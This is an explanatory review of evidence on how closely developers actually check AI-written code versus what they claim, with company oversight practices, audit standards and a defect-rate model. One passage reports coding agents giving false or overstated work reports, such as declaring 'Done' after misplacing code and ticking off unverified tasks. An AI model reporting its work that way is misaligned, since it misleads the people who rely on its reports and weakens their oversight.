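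Both engineers do more than click "Approve". The first uses review agents that read the diff, run the tests and draft a review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. This engineer once found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, although the automated run had passed. The repository shows that the team fixed it before merging. The second engineer checks the tests that agents write and looks for needless complexity. Both said review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values.

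The study can't show whether the engineers read as much as they said. The lead had agent transcripts only from his own computer, and an approval doesn't record whether the engineer read the code. One engineer approved eight connected pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review. The pull requests changed 1,325 lines in total, which would take between 35 and 75 minutes to read at the speeds in the eye-tracking experiment. The engineer may not have reviewed the code properly, but could also have read it earlier and posted the reviews together, or checked only what an agent had found.

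Two people are far too few to establish how common partial reading is. Even if both answers count as admitting to skipped lines and the pair were a random sample of engineers, the true share who skip lines could be anywhere from about 16% to 100%. They were also answering their manager, who had said he might quote them anonymously. This probably gave them a reason to overstate how much they read, which makes the first engineer's admission more believable.

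### More deletions, but not more checking

A larger study, *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares survey answers with logs, though it concerns editing code rather than checking it. The researchers asked 62 professional developers whether they had edited or modified their own code more or less often since they started using AI. Half reported no change, 43.5% an increase and 6.5% a decrease.

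The researchers also analysed two years of logs from 800 devices running code editors made by JetBrains, a software company. Half the devices belonged to people who had come to use the company's AI assistant regularly. Between October 2022 and September 2024, monthly deletions per device rose by about 102 each month among AI users, or roughly 2,300 over the whole period, and by about 8 each month among the others.

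Deletions here include backspaces and undone actions, so they are a poor measure of checking. A developer can read 200 lines, find them correct and delete nothing, or delete a whole function because she changed her mind about the feature. AI users also typed much more over time. If they had made as many extra deletions per extra character typed as the other developers did, their deletions would have grown by about 60 a month. More typing could therefore explain over half of the rise.

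The survey and the logs are consistent, because the average goes up if half of developers edit as much as before and many of the rest edit far more.

Researchers can't match the two samples either. JetBrains invited survey participants from a panel of people who had agreed to help with research, while the logs are anonymous. A few people may be in both by chance, but the researchers couldn't have identified them. The groups also used different tools. More survey participants used ChatGPT than JetBrains' assistant, and a developer who used only ChatGPT would have counted as a non-user in the logs. One participant said of AI-written code, "I triple-check it", but the researchers can't use the logs to verify that.

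The logged action closest to checking is starting a debugger, a tool that runs a program step by step to find faults. Over the two years, how often AI users started a debugger stayed about the same, while other developers did so slightly less. The survey had no question about debugging, so there are no answers to compare with these logs. Sergeyuk and colleagues warn that the logs and the survey answers measure different things and aren't interchangeable.

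### A precedent from before AI tools

Even before AI wrote any of their code, developers overestimated how much time they spent testing it. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021) reports that Beller and colleagues monitored 416 software developers for around five months. The developers estimated that they spent half of their time testing, but records from their code editors showed a quarter. *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) likewise reports that developers often say they divide their time evenly between writing code and testing, when the measured split is about 75% writing code and 25% testing.

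Summaries of the research agree less about how many developers did no testing. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* reports that most "do not really test", *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) reports that half did no testing, and *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* reports that "some" did none.

Developers' estimates of their testing time were twice what records of their own work showed. The true error may be smaller, because editor records can miss tests that happen elsewhere. For example, the developer at the online shop tests the checkout page by typing an expired code into it in a web browser, and she would reasonably include that time in her estimate.

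The result also doesn't justify halving today's survey figures. Beller and colleagues compared shares of working time, while Sonar's 48% is the share of people who say they always do something. A developer might estimate that she spends twice as much time testing as she really does and still be right that she tests every change.

### How large the directly measured gap is

Only two of these studies, the METR trial and the eye-tracking experiment, compare what developers said about checking AI code with a relevant measure of what the same developers did. None of the studies compares the share of AI-written changes that developers say they checked with the share they did check. In the METR trial, the gap between statements and behaviour could be zero or substantial, depending on how much AI code the developers kept. In the eye-tracking experiment, the gap is small, and developers both overstated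 and understated their checking.

| Study | What developers said | What the record showed | Gap in checking AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 75% read every line of the AI code they used | About 9% of time went on reviewing and cleaning AI output | Unknown, possibly none |
| Khojah and colleagues | 20 of 32 reviewed AI-labelled code no differently | Up to 60% more time on labelled code across the group, with no closer scanning | More time than many reported, but less thoroughness than some claimed |
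| *Who Approved This?* | Two engineers gave 3 and 4 out of 5 for reading every line | Approvals on all 263 merges, but no record of reading | Not measured |
| Sergeyuk and colleagues | Half edited their code as often as before | Deletions rose faster among AI users | Not measured |
| Beller and colleagues | Testing took half of their time | Testing took a quarter of their time | None measured, but a twofold overstatement of testing before AI tools |

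## Why stated and observed checking differ

Suppose the developer at the online shop says in a survey that she always checks AI-written code, but the records of her week don't show that she checked the discount change. She may be wrong about her own habits. She may also count something as a check that the researcher wouldn't, such as the agent's tests passing, or she may have made a check that the records missed. Several explanations often predict the same survey result, so telling them apart usually takes an experiment. Few such experiments have involved developers, and much of the research on misreporting comes from studies of hospitals, gyms and smartphone use.

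### Wanting to look careful

Reviewing code is part of a developer's job, so admitting to skipping it can feel like admitting to negligence. If social desirability bias is strong, developers will overstate how much they check, and overstate it less when they expect someone to verify their answers.

Hand hygiene is probably the closest well-studied parallel to checking AI-generated code. Both are professional duties that come up many times a day, interrupt other work and usually have no visible consequence when skipped. Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues asked 93 physicians and 225 nurses in six German hospitals how often they disinfected their hands when they should (*Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, 2022). On average, physicians said 87% of the time and nurses 84%. Observers on ward rounds recorded rates 28.1 percentage points lower for physicians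 and 18.5 points lower for nurses. The gap was widest just before tasks that require sterile conditions, such as changing a dressing, where physicians reported 93% and observers saw 32%.

Staff knew about the observers, so their usual rates may have been lower still. Fewer than a third of staff answered the survey, and the researchers couldn't match answers to observed individuals. *Comparison of Perceived and Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance in Healthcare Workers* reported observed compliance of 27% for physicians and 29% for nurses, though the workers generally believed that they complied. A mismatch between samples can't easily explain that gap, because 53 of the 83 observed workers also completed the questionnaire.

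The gap between reported and observed rates in hospital research varies too much to be used to correct what developers report. Lamping and colleagues cite a study in Thailand where the reported rate was 82.4% and the observed rate was 23.2%, and another in Germany where the two differed by only two percentage points. These rates are also shares of occasions, while Sonar's 48% is a share of people. The hospital research does show that professionals can greatly overstate how often they perform a routine duty.

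A gap between what physicians say they do and what they actually do doesn't show that they are trying to look good. Lamping and colleagues suggest that physicians may be unaware of what they do, and cite research on students in which overconfidence was unrelated to social desirability.

Many developers also admit that their checking is incomplete. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, and roughly half of Sonar's didn't fully agree that they always check. That is hard to explain if most respondents were anxious to look careful. However, people who admit a fault can still understate it. The German physicians admitted to missing about 13% of occasions, while observers saw them miss about 41%.

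Researchers could test for this bias with a method from election surveys. After the 2010 US midterm elections, Hanmer, Banks and White told some respondents that public records show who voted, and those respondents reported their own voting more accurately. A survey could likewise tell a random group of developers that researchers will compare their answers with tool logs. The warning might also make people think harder, so the survey should ask another group to think carefully, without mentioning logs.

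Asking people about their colleagues is a weaker test. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. Reported use was 30 points higher for peers, but as KQED, a public broadcaster, points out, students may have understated their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both.

### Describing a rule instead of a week

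People overstate good behaviour even in web surveys, where there is no interviewer to impress. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?*, Brenner and DeLamater (2016) suggest that respondents answer a different question from the one asked. Someone asked how often she exercises may answer as though asked whether she is the sort of person who exercises. Similarly, a developer might read "I always check AI code" as "I'm a careful engineer" and agree because she believes in that rule.

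Brenner and DeLamater had students answer a web survey about exercise and then text their main activities for five days. Only a randomly chosen group knew that the study was about exercise. The researchers compared the survey answers with the text messages and with campus gym records. Students overreported exercise in the survey, and those who knew the topic exercised more during the five days. The messages from students who didn't know the topic showed no such bias.

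If developers do the same, general questions will produce higher figures than questions about a particular occasion, even in anonymous surveys. O'Brien and colleagues found this pattern among scientists, though their respondents may also have left checks out of their written accounts. The hospital results support this explanation less well. When Lamping and colleagues asked physicians about five specific situations instead of hand hygiene overall, their answers were still 25 points above the observed rate. However, those questions were about habits in each situation rather than a particular day.

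Researchers could record developers' screens for a week and have them text updates about their work, without mentioning checking. On the last day, they would ask the developers how often they had checked AI code that week. If the texts matched the recordings but the developers reported more checking than either showed, poor memory would be an unlikely cause, because they would be recalling only the past week.

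### Remembering the careful cases

Developers who judge their habits by the cases that come to mind will overstate how much they check, because an afternoon spent tracing a fault in an agent's code is easier to remember than thirty edits accepted in a few seconds each. The error should grow as time passes.

Research on phones and social media shows how inaccurate such recall can be. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's reports of their media use with device logs. Across 44 studies the correlation was 0.38, so the reports explained only about 14% of the variation in logged use. The average report was within 5% of the logged average in just 3 of 49 comparisons. Parry and colleagues note that behaviour is especially hard to recall when it is frequent and part of daily life, as accepting an agent's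 edits would be.

In Parry and colleagues' comparisons of reported and actual media use, 23 showed overreporting and 23 showed underreporting. Ordinary forgetting would therefore make individual developers' answers unreliable without making developers as a group look more careful than they are. Only selective memory would do that, and these results don't directly support that explanation. Unlike checking code, media use isn't a professional duty, and many people would rather report less of it.

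Self-reports may be more accurate when people are asked soon after the behaviour. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents' logged social media use averaged 1.64 hours. They reported an average of 1.44 hours when asked about the past year and 1.63 hours when asked after the tracking period. The reports of recent use showed little overall bias, although many individuals could still have been wrong.

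To test selective memory, researchers could ask some developers about ten recorded changes the same evening and others about ten a month later. If the second group overstated its checking more, that would point to memory, because the wish to look careful should be about as strong on both dates.

### What "always", "carefully" and "validate" mean

Two developers with identical habits can give different answers because "always" and "carefully" have no agreed threshold. This is how some of Sonar's respondents could "somewhat" agree that they always check, and some respondents in Wu and colleagues' study could say they review code carefully while agreeing that line-by-line review can't keep up.

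The verb in a survey question also matters. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a published study plan, covers every way professionals judge such code, but its questionnaire asks how they "validate" it because pilot respondents found that word easier to understand. The researchers acknowledge that "validate" suggests confirming that code is valid, which is narrower than what they want to study.

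Clearer survey wording may not close the gap. Lamping and colleagues asked for percentages partly because words such as "always" had made earlier hygiene studies hard to interpret, and they still found large overstatements. A survey could ask some developers, chosen at random, whether they always check AI code, and ask the rest how many of their last ten AI-written changes they read in full. If vague wording causes most of the mismatch, the answers about the last ten changes should agree closely with recordings.

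### Familiar code and understood code

A developer who has spent twenty minutes watching an agent write a function for discount codes has seen the file names, the plan and several versions of the code. The code feels familiar, and she may mistake this for knowing why it works. If she does, she would sincerely report a careful review even though she couldn't say how the function handles a discount code that expires today.

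In Balepur and colleagues' study, students built better games with an agent but correctly answered fewer questions about their own code. Low scores alone don't show that the students were mistaken about how well they understood the code, because they may have known that they didn't understand it. The accounts O'Brien and colleagues collected are more suggestive of such a mistake. Respondents' confidence varied with programming experience, but the checks they described hardly did, and confidence wasn't reliably related to the checks. Their confidence seems to have come partly from something other than checking.

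Many agent users, however, recognize that code they didn't write is hard to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% called understanding and reviewing it very or extremely demanding, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Researchers could measure false familiarity by asking developers to rate their understanding of a change, predict what it does with several awkward inputs, and then rate their understanding again. A sharp fall in the ratings would be good evidence that the developers had overestimated their understanding.

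### Counting a successful run as review

For some developers, checking code mainly means running it. A developer who types an expired discount code into the checkout page and sees an error message has checked the change, and could honestly say so in a survey. But a researcher who looks for opened diffs or review comments would find no evidence of that check.

If this explains much of the gap, people who say they check AI-generated code will run it far more often than they read it. That was true of the scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study, but in Wu and colleagues' study, more agent users inspected diffs than relied on automated tests. The explanation therefore seems to fit scientists better than professional developers.

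Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, analysed logs of 45 coding-agent sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent verification after the last edit (uncertainty range 17% to 36%). A developer who counts any such verification as checking could truthfully say that most changes were checked, whether or not she read them. The sample is small, and the logs can miss what a person did elsewhere.

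As a simple test, researchers could describe a few cases to respondents, such as a change that passed its tests and that the developer merged without opening the diff, and ask whether they would call each change checked. The researchers could then recalculate the survey results under each respondent's own definition.

### Taking the agent's word for it

Agents usually finish a task with a short report of what they changed and tested. A developer who reads "all tests pass" may believe that the change is well tested, although she has seen only the agent's report.

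In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 of these reports, from sessions in the SWE-chat collection, with records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This doesn't mean that most claims were wrong, because a report usually contains several. In the 409 reports used to test an automated detector, the researchers could determine whether a claim was accurate for an average of nearly six claims per report.

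They also classified 339 faulty claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 6% misreported the outcome of a check. More often, the agent had run a test, but the test proved less than the agent claimed. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place, so the pull request hadn't changed. In another, a plugin passed a test with a simulated client and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start, but the user's next attempt hung.

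Agents' to-do lists have a similar problem. Khan and Kumar found that 58% of the items agents marked complete after editing code had no verification between the edit and being marked complete.

These figures show that relying on an agent's account is risky, but not how many developers do so. Yang and colleagues warn against treating 37% as the rate for the whole SWE-chat collection, and the admitted errors came to light because users had challenged the agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said they often saw agents say they had finished when parts were missing or broken, so many developers have reason to be sceptical. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, practitioners said they relied less on trust and explanations for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones.

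An experiment could measure this reliance by giving developers finished changes to a practice project, some with false reports that the tests had passed. If developers ran the tests themselves less often when they received such a report, but later said they had checked the change, that would strongly support the explanation.

### Checking by risk

A developer at an online shop might read every line of code that touches payments but accept a new button colour without checking it. If she answers a survey with the payment code in mind, the share of all her changes that she checks will make her look careless.

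This explanation predicts that unchecked changes will be more common where mistakes matter less. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agent-written tests without review more often than agent-written bug fixes, and several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* said they were stricter with production code.

Other evidence suggests that personal habit matters more than risk. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities. As expected, more developers allowed high autonomy in testing (53%) than in security and compliance (39%). But consistent differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained and may include developers' own judgments about which activities are risky.

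Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving agent actions without close review more often than other respondents did, for six of the seven types of action. These approvals were for actions rather than finished code, and these developers may have had other safeguards, but the pattern is still the opposite of what we would expect if developers checked riskier work more closely.

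Independent engineers could test this explanation by rating the risk of recorded changes without knowing which ones the developers had checked. If it is right, they should rate most of the unchecked changes as low-risk. If developers instead skip checks because they are tired or rushed, risky changes should also be common among the unchecked ones.

### Different people, doubtful answers and changing habits

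Surveys and the records they are compared with usually cover different people. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of researchers who experiment on animals, had this problem. For their latest publication, 44% of respondents said they had reported assigning animals to groups at random, and 18% said they had reported calculating the sample size in advance. Reviews of published papers generally found these steps reported in 27% and 0.5% of papers. Careful scientists may have been more likely to answer, or respondents may have overstated their rigour, and there was too little data to tell which. Surveying and recording the same people would rule out the first explanation, but a large gap remained in the hospitals where many workers were both surveyed and observed.

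Careless or automated answers could inflate the share of developers who say they check carefully. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of their submissions, so the problem is real, but its effect on a headline figure may be modest. If a tenth of Sonar's answers had been fake and all of them had claimed to always check, the share among real respondents would have been about 42% instead of 48%. Publishing results with and without strict screening would show how much these answers matter. Wu and colleagues' main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment channels, though only one had many suspiciously fast responses.

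Habits can also change between a survey and a measurement. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned developers twice. The second time, one participant recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another said they now spent more time wondering whether code was correct. Overall, people who answered both times shifted moderately toward verification. An old survey could therefore overstate or understate current checking, and the only way to avoid this is to collect both kinds of evidence in the same weeks.

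### Checks that leave no record

Missing records can make honest people look like exaggerators. The longer and more broadly researchers observe them, the more the apparent gap should shrink.

*Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller et al., 2019), a study from before coding agents, logged the code editors of 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years. It found signs of a common type of automated test in only 43% of the projects whose developers said they had such tests. Among developers with at least 88 logged sessions, the figure rose to 73%. This more active group contained a larger share of very experienced developers, which may explain part of the rise. But many of the apparently missing tests had probably not come up during a short period of logging.

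Some of the evidence from that study counts against the developers. In sessions where they could have run tests in the editor, they did so only 8% of the time, though some may have run them elsewhere.

Research on debugging raises the same difficulty. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021) cites a study in which developers spent 14% of their active editor time in the debugger but reported spending 20% to 60% of their working time on debugging. Although researchers have called this overestimation, at least part of the difference may be real work that the measurement missed, since people also debug without a debugger, by reading code or printing intermediate values.

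Researchers could test how much of the gap between stated and observed checking of AI-written code comes from missing records. They could start with the repository record of a change, then add the tool log, the screen recording and finally eye tracking. The more checks these additions revealed, the more of the gap missing records would explain. They would not explain cases where a developer claimed to have made a check that even the full recording didn't show.

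### Ranking the explanations

The explanations below are ranked by how well the evidence supports each as a cause of the apparent gap between stated and observed checking of AI-written code. Those in the middle are nearly tied.

| Rank | Explanation | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that leave no record | Repositories and logs miss most reading and manual testing |
| 2 | Vague words | Developers' own answers show that "always" and "carefully" are elastic |
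| 3 | Different populations | Nearly every comparison has this flaw, though its size is unknown |
| 4 | Counting runs and tests as review | Well supported for scientists, less so for professional developers |
| 5 | Checking by risk | Interviews and merge records support it, but habits may matter more |
| 6 | Describing a rule | Good experimental evidence on exercise, only suggestive evidence on code |
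| 7 | Social desirability bias | Likely to some degree, but many developers admit to incomplete checking |
| 8 | Changed behaviour | Habits do change, but in both directions |
| 9 | Relying on the agent's report | The reports are often wrong, but how many developers trust them is unclear |
| 10 | Remembering the careful cases | Poor recall is common, but a consistent bias toward careful cases is unproven |
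| 11 | Mistaking familiarity for understanding | Plausible, but many developers say they don't fully understand the code |
| 12 | Careless or automated answers | Common in at least one survey, with probably modest effects |

The top three explanations don't require developers to be wrong about their own habits. They rank highest partly because researchers can detect them by comparing questionnaires with records, whereas detecting false beliefs requires observing the same people closely. The hospital studies are a reason not to dismiss the lower-ranked causes. Many health workers believed they were following a rule much clearer than "check the code", but observers often saw them break it.

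## What the gap means for claims that humans oversee AI-written code

Companies also make claims about checking, often on behalf of thousands of developers. These claims usually describe a rule or a step in a process, such as approval by an engineer, and seldom come with evidence of how closely anybody reads the code. In 2026, however, teams at two leading AI companies said openly that people no longer have to review every change.

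### What companies claim about their own code

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The 75% measures how much code AI writes, so it isn't evidence of what engineers do before they approve it. The Decoder's news summary, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, changed "approved" to "reviewed by human developers". The two may mean much the same at Google, because its definition of approval includes understanding the code. At a company without such a standard, the same change would imply that engineers had read the code when they might only have clicked to approve it.

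*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote every line of an internal product, about a million lines in five months. The product's team grew from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The article states that "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and later that "Humans always remain in the loop". Both can be true, because the second sentence refers to setting priorities, turning user feedback into requirements and validating outcomes. Someone who read only that sentence would probably assume that a person reads the code.

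In principle, the engineers could have read all the code. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or about 2,300 lines. Reading that much at the speeds in the eye-tracking experiment would take one to two hours a day, or more if the agent rewrote a lot of its own work. But Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing agent-written code, reports that once the third engineer joined, the team could not review pull requests as fast as they came in.

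Anthropic's staff have described its practice in several ways. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that a group of Claude instances reviews pull requests and catches "pretty much every bug", and that a human still approves them afterward. Fung (2026) writes in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that the Claude Code team's old norm was "Humans review everything", but that people now review where their expertise matters, for example in security-sensitive code.

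*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, gives the most detailed account. Claude writes about 80% of merged code, and Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some codebases require human approval. In others, Claude can review and merge changes, while the company logs every approval and has people check a sample weighted towards risky changes. The article also describes engineers as "owning final approval", which is true of the changes Claude merges only if "owning" means being responsible for those changes.

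Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, also bases its policy on responsibility. *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* (Smith, 2026) reports that the project makes contributors answerable for reviewing and testing AI-generated code but leaves disclosure of AI use voluntary. This establishes who is to blame for a bad contribution, but without mandatory disclosure Debian can't identify all the AI-written contributions or find out what share of them anyone checked.

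### Human sign-off after failures at Amazon

Amazon is the best-known example of a company that tightened human review after failures, though it disputes much of the story. In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that AI tools had been able to change live systems without mandatory peer review. Amazon blamed "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls and announced new safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule applied to access by agents. Reviewing access to live systems is also different from reading code.

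Amazon's shopping site had more outages in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, again citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed the tool's bad advice, and that none involved AI-written code.

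*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal note did promise "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day programme that required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and this report can both be accurate if the two-reviewer rule covered all changes to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

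The same report attributes an outage on 5 March, with 6.3 million lost orders, to a change that somebody deployed without formal approval. Requiring a second approval would not stop changes that skip the first. Outages are also weak evidence about the oversight of AI. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* discusses two large failures in November 2026, at Microsoft and the US aviation regulator. Nobody has linked either to AI, and both began with routine changes that got past existing safeguards.

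### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but it doesn't apply to most AI-written code because it covers only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. After a postponement in 2026, the article applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

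The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. Awareness is a modest goal, because a developer who knows about automation bias can still approve the fiftieth request of the day without reading it.

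Under the EU AI Act, a coding agent that changes an online shop's discount function isn't in a high-risk category. If the agent writes a program that ranks job applicants, that program is probably high-risk, but Article 14 then covers human oversight of the rankings. It doesn't require anyone to read the source code, though other parts of the Act cover testing and quality management. Article 14 requires people to check a particular output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

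### What auditors accept

For many software companies, audits matter more than the AI Act. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over security and related matters. SOC 2's criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes, among other steps. The wording quoted in Mirage Security's post *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* doesn't mention a person reading code.

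Auditors mostly work from records. Change tickets usually serve as the primary evidence, according to *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* from ISACA, a professional association for auditors of computer systems. Pull requests can also serve as evidence. GitHub's *Demonstrating end-to-end traceability with pull requests* (2023) presents them as a trail from the request for a change to its approval, with approvals by people and automated systems shown in the same place. Vanta, which sells compliance software, has an automated test that looks for these approvals. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a Vanta user asked how to stop the test from constantly flagging merges that no human had approved.

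If a colleague at the online shop opens the discount change and clicks "Approve" four seconds later, the automated test passes. For 71 merges at the fintech startup described earlier, the only valid approval came from an agent.

The blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that SOC 2 and similar standards rest on the assumption that whoever approved a change understood it. That may well have been the intention, but approval never proved understanding, even when people wrote all the code. The two-person rule in SLSA's *Source*, a set of security levels for software, has the same weakness. Its top level requires two trusted people to review every change to protected branches, which makes it harder for one person to slip in malicious code. An older version specified that the reviewer be "able and encouraged" to make an informed decision (SLSA), but such a reviewer could still approve a change without reading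 the code.

However, an honest description of automated checking can be compatible with an audit. Mirage Security used to require an engineer's approval for every pull request, but it then worked out a policy with its auditors under which most pull requests need no human review.

### How many defects a light review misses

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 1,000 AI-written changes, 50 of them defective, and merges each one unless a reviewer finds something wrong with it. If people read every change carefully and careful reading catches 60% of the defective ones, they catch 30 of the 50.

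Now suppose that only 85% of changes get any review. Of those reviews, 40% are careful and 60% are skims that catch 15% of defects. If defects are spread evenly, the results are:

| | Changes | Defective | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 340 | 17 | 10.2 |
| Skimmed | 510 | 25.5 | 3.8 |
| Not reviewed | 150 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 14.0 |

Reviewers catch about 14 of the 50 defects: 50 × 0.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.15) ≈ 14. The company could truthfully say that people review 85% of its AI-written code, even though the other 36 defects get through.

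Making review compulsory would help little. Reviewing all 1,000 changes with the same mix of careful reviews and skims catches 16 or 17 defects, whereas reading the original 850 carefully catches 25 or 26. Requiring two approvals for every change could leave the company catching no more defects than it did originally. If both reviewers skim, and each has an independent 15% chance of spotting a defect, they catch about 14.

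Choosing which changes to read carefully helps more. If the 340 carefully read changes contained 30 of the defects and the skimmed ones contained 15, reviewers would catch about 20 defects without reading any more.

A gap between stated and observed checking matters most for the share of reviews that are careful. If developers told the company that 80% of their reviews were careful and the true share was 40%, the company would expect to catch about 22 defects and would actually catch 14. Surveys and logs can supply only some of the inputs:

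| Input | Value in the example | Possible source of a real value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a defect | 5% | Later bug fixes, which give a minimum |
| Changes that get any review | 85% | Repository records |
| Reviews that are careful | 40% | Surveys about particular changes, compared with recordings |
| Defects caught by careful reading | 60% | Experiments with planted defects |
| Defects caught by a skim | 15% | Experiments with planted defects |

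Researchers know most about the second input, although their answers depend on what they count as review. They know much less about the last two inputs. The eye-tracking experiment measured neither, and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands involved a different task from finding faults in code.

### When tests, proofs and AI reviewers do the work

Light human reading can be a sensible choice where other checks for defects, such as AI review and tests, are strong. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 30 of the 50 defects, and people skim every change and catch 15% of the remaining 20. Together they catch 33, more than careful human reading catches alone, and people spend far less time. Tests also run again whenever the code changes, and few people would be willing to reread it that often.

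A formal proof can do more than a test, because it shows that code has a stated property for every input the proof covers. But somebody still has to state the right property. If the agent at the online shop misunderstands when discount codes expire, it can state the wrong rule and prove that its function follows it.

Clinton gives some evidence that AI review works at Anthropic. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show how many defects the reviews caught. The current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website, which is a more useful measure. That result is respectable because those bugs had all escaped earlier checks, but it is far from "pretty much every bug", even if bugs that cause incidents are harder to spot than most. The test would also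 be too easy if the records of past incidents that the AI reviewers draw on covered the same bugs.

The article also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a good measure because customers care about it more than about comments. But the 35% figure covers all of Intercom's changes, and other improvements could have caused the fall.

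Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Clinton writes that Anthropic's reviewing agents, each with a narrow focus, "do not share biases and blindspots", but provides no data. Different instructions probably help, though agents built on the same model may well misunderstand the same requirement. The question matters beyond Anthropic because 47% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote.

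A company could measure this by planting 50 defects and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers catch 30 each and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 8 (50 × 0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch about 42. If they both miss the same 20, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Anthropic already inserts malicious changes to test new AI reviewers before trusting them, so it could probably publish such figures.

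Anyone who claims that humans oversee AI-written code should also name the checks they rely on. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for customers, describes successful organisations as rebuilding their processes around AI while "ensuring that humans stay in the loop". That phrase could mean reading every line or glancing at a dashboard once a week. A statement such as "AI agents and tests check every change, and engineers read all code that handles payments" would reassure some customers less, but they could find out whether it was true.

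### Evidence that would support an oversight claim

A company that wants to know how its developers check AI-written code should ask about the last change they merged rather than their usual habits. It should ask whether the developer opened the diff, read all of it, ran the code, or looked at what the tests covered. It should also sample merged changes at random, rather than sampling developers, and question the people responsible for those changes.

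The company can then have an independent engineer reread a random sample. A small sample can make the original review look more effective than it was. In the earlier example, 36 defects got through, so 100 randomly chosen merged changes would contain three or four of them. An auditor who catches 60% of defects would usually find about two, but roughly one time in ten she would find none.

Anthropic's human checks of automated approvals are a sample of this kind. Weighting the sample towards risky changes is a good use of reviewers' time, but the company would have to correct for the weighting before estimating an overall defect rate. Clinton doesn't report how often the human reviewers disagree with the AI's decision. That rate would be more informative than any number in the article.

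An auditor who rereads approved code can find the remaining defects but can't tell whether the original reviewer read it. To check that, the auditor could ask the reviewer to explain the change and predict what it does with an awkward input. The auditor should ask within a day or two of the approval, because some people will forget a change they read properly.

Logs are more useful when someone also interviews the developer. A log might show that she had a 400-line diff open for eight seconds. She might explain that she had already read the code in her editor as the agent wrote it, which the editor's records could support, or she might admit that she was in a hurry.

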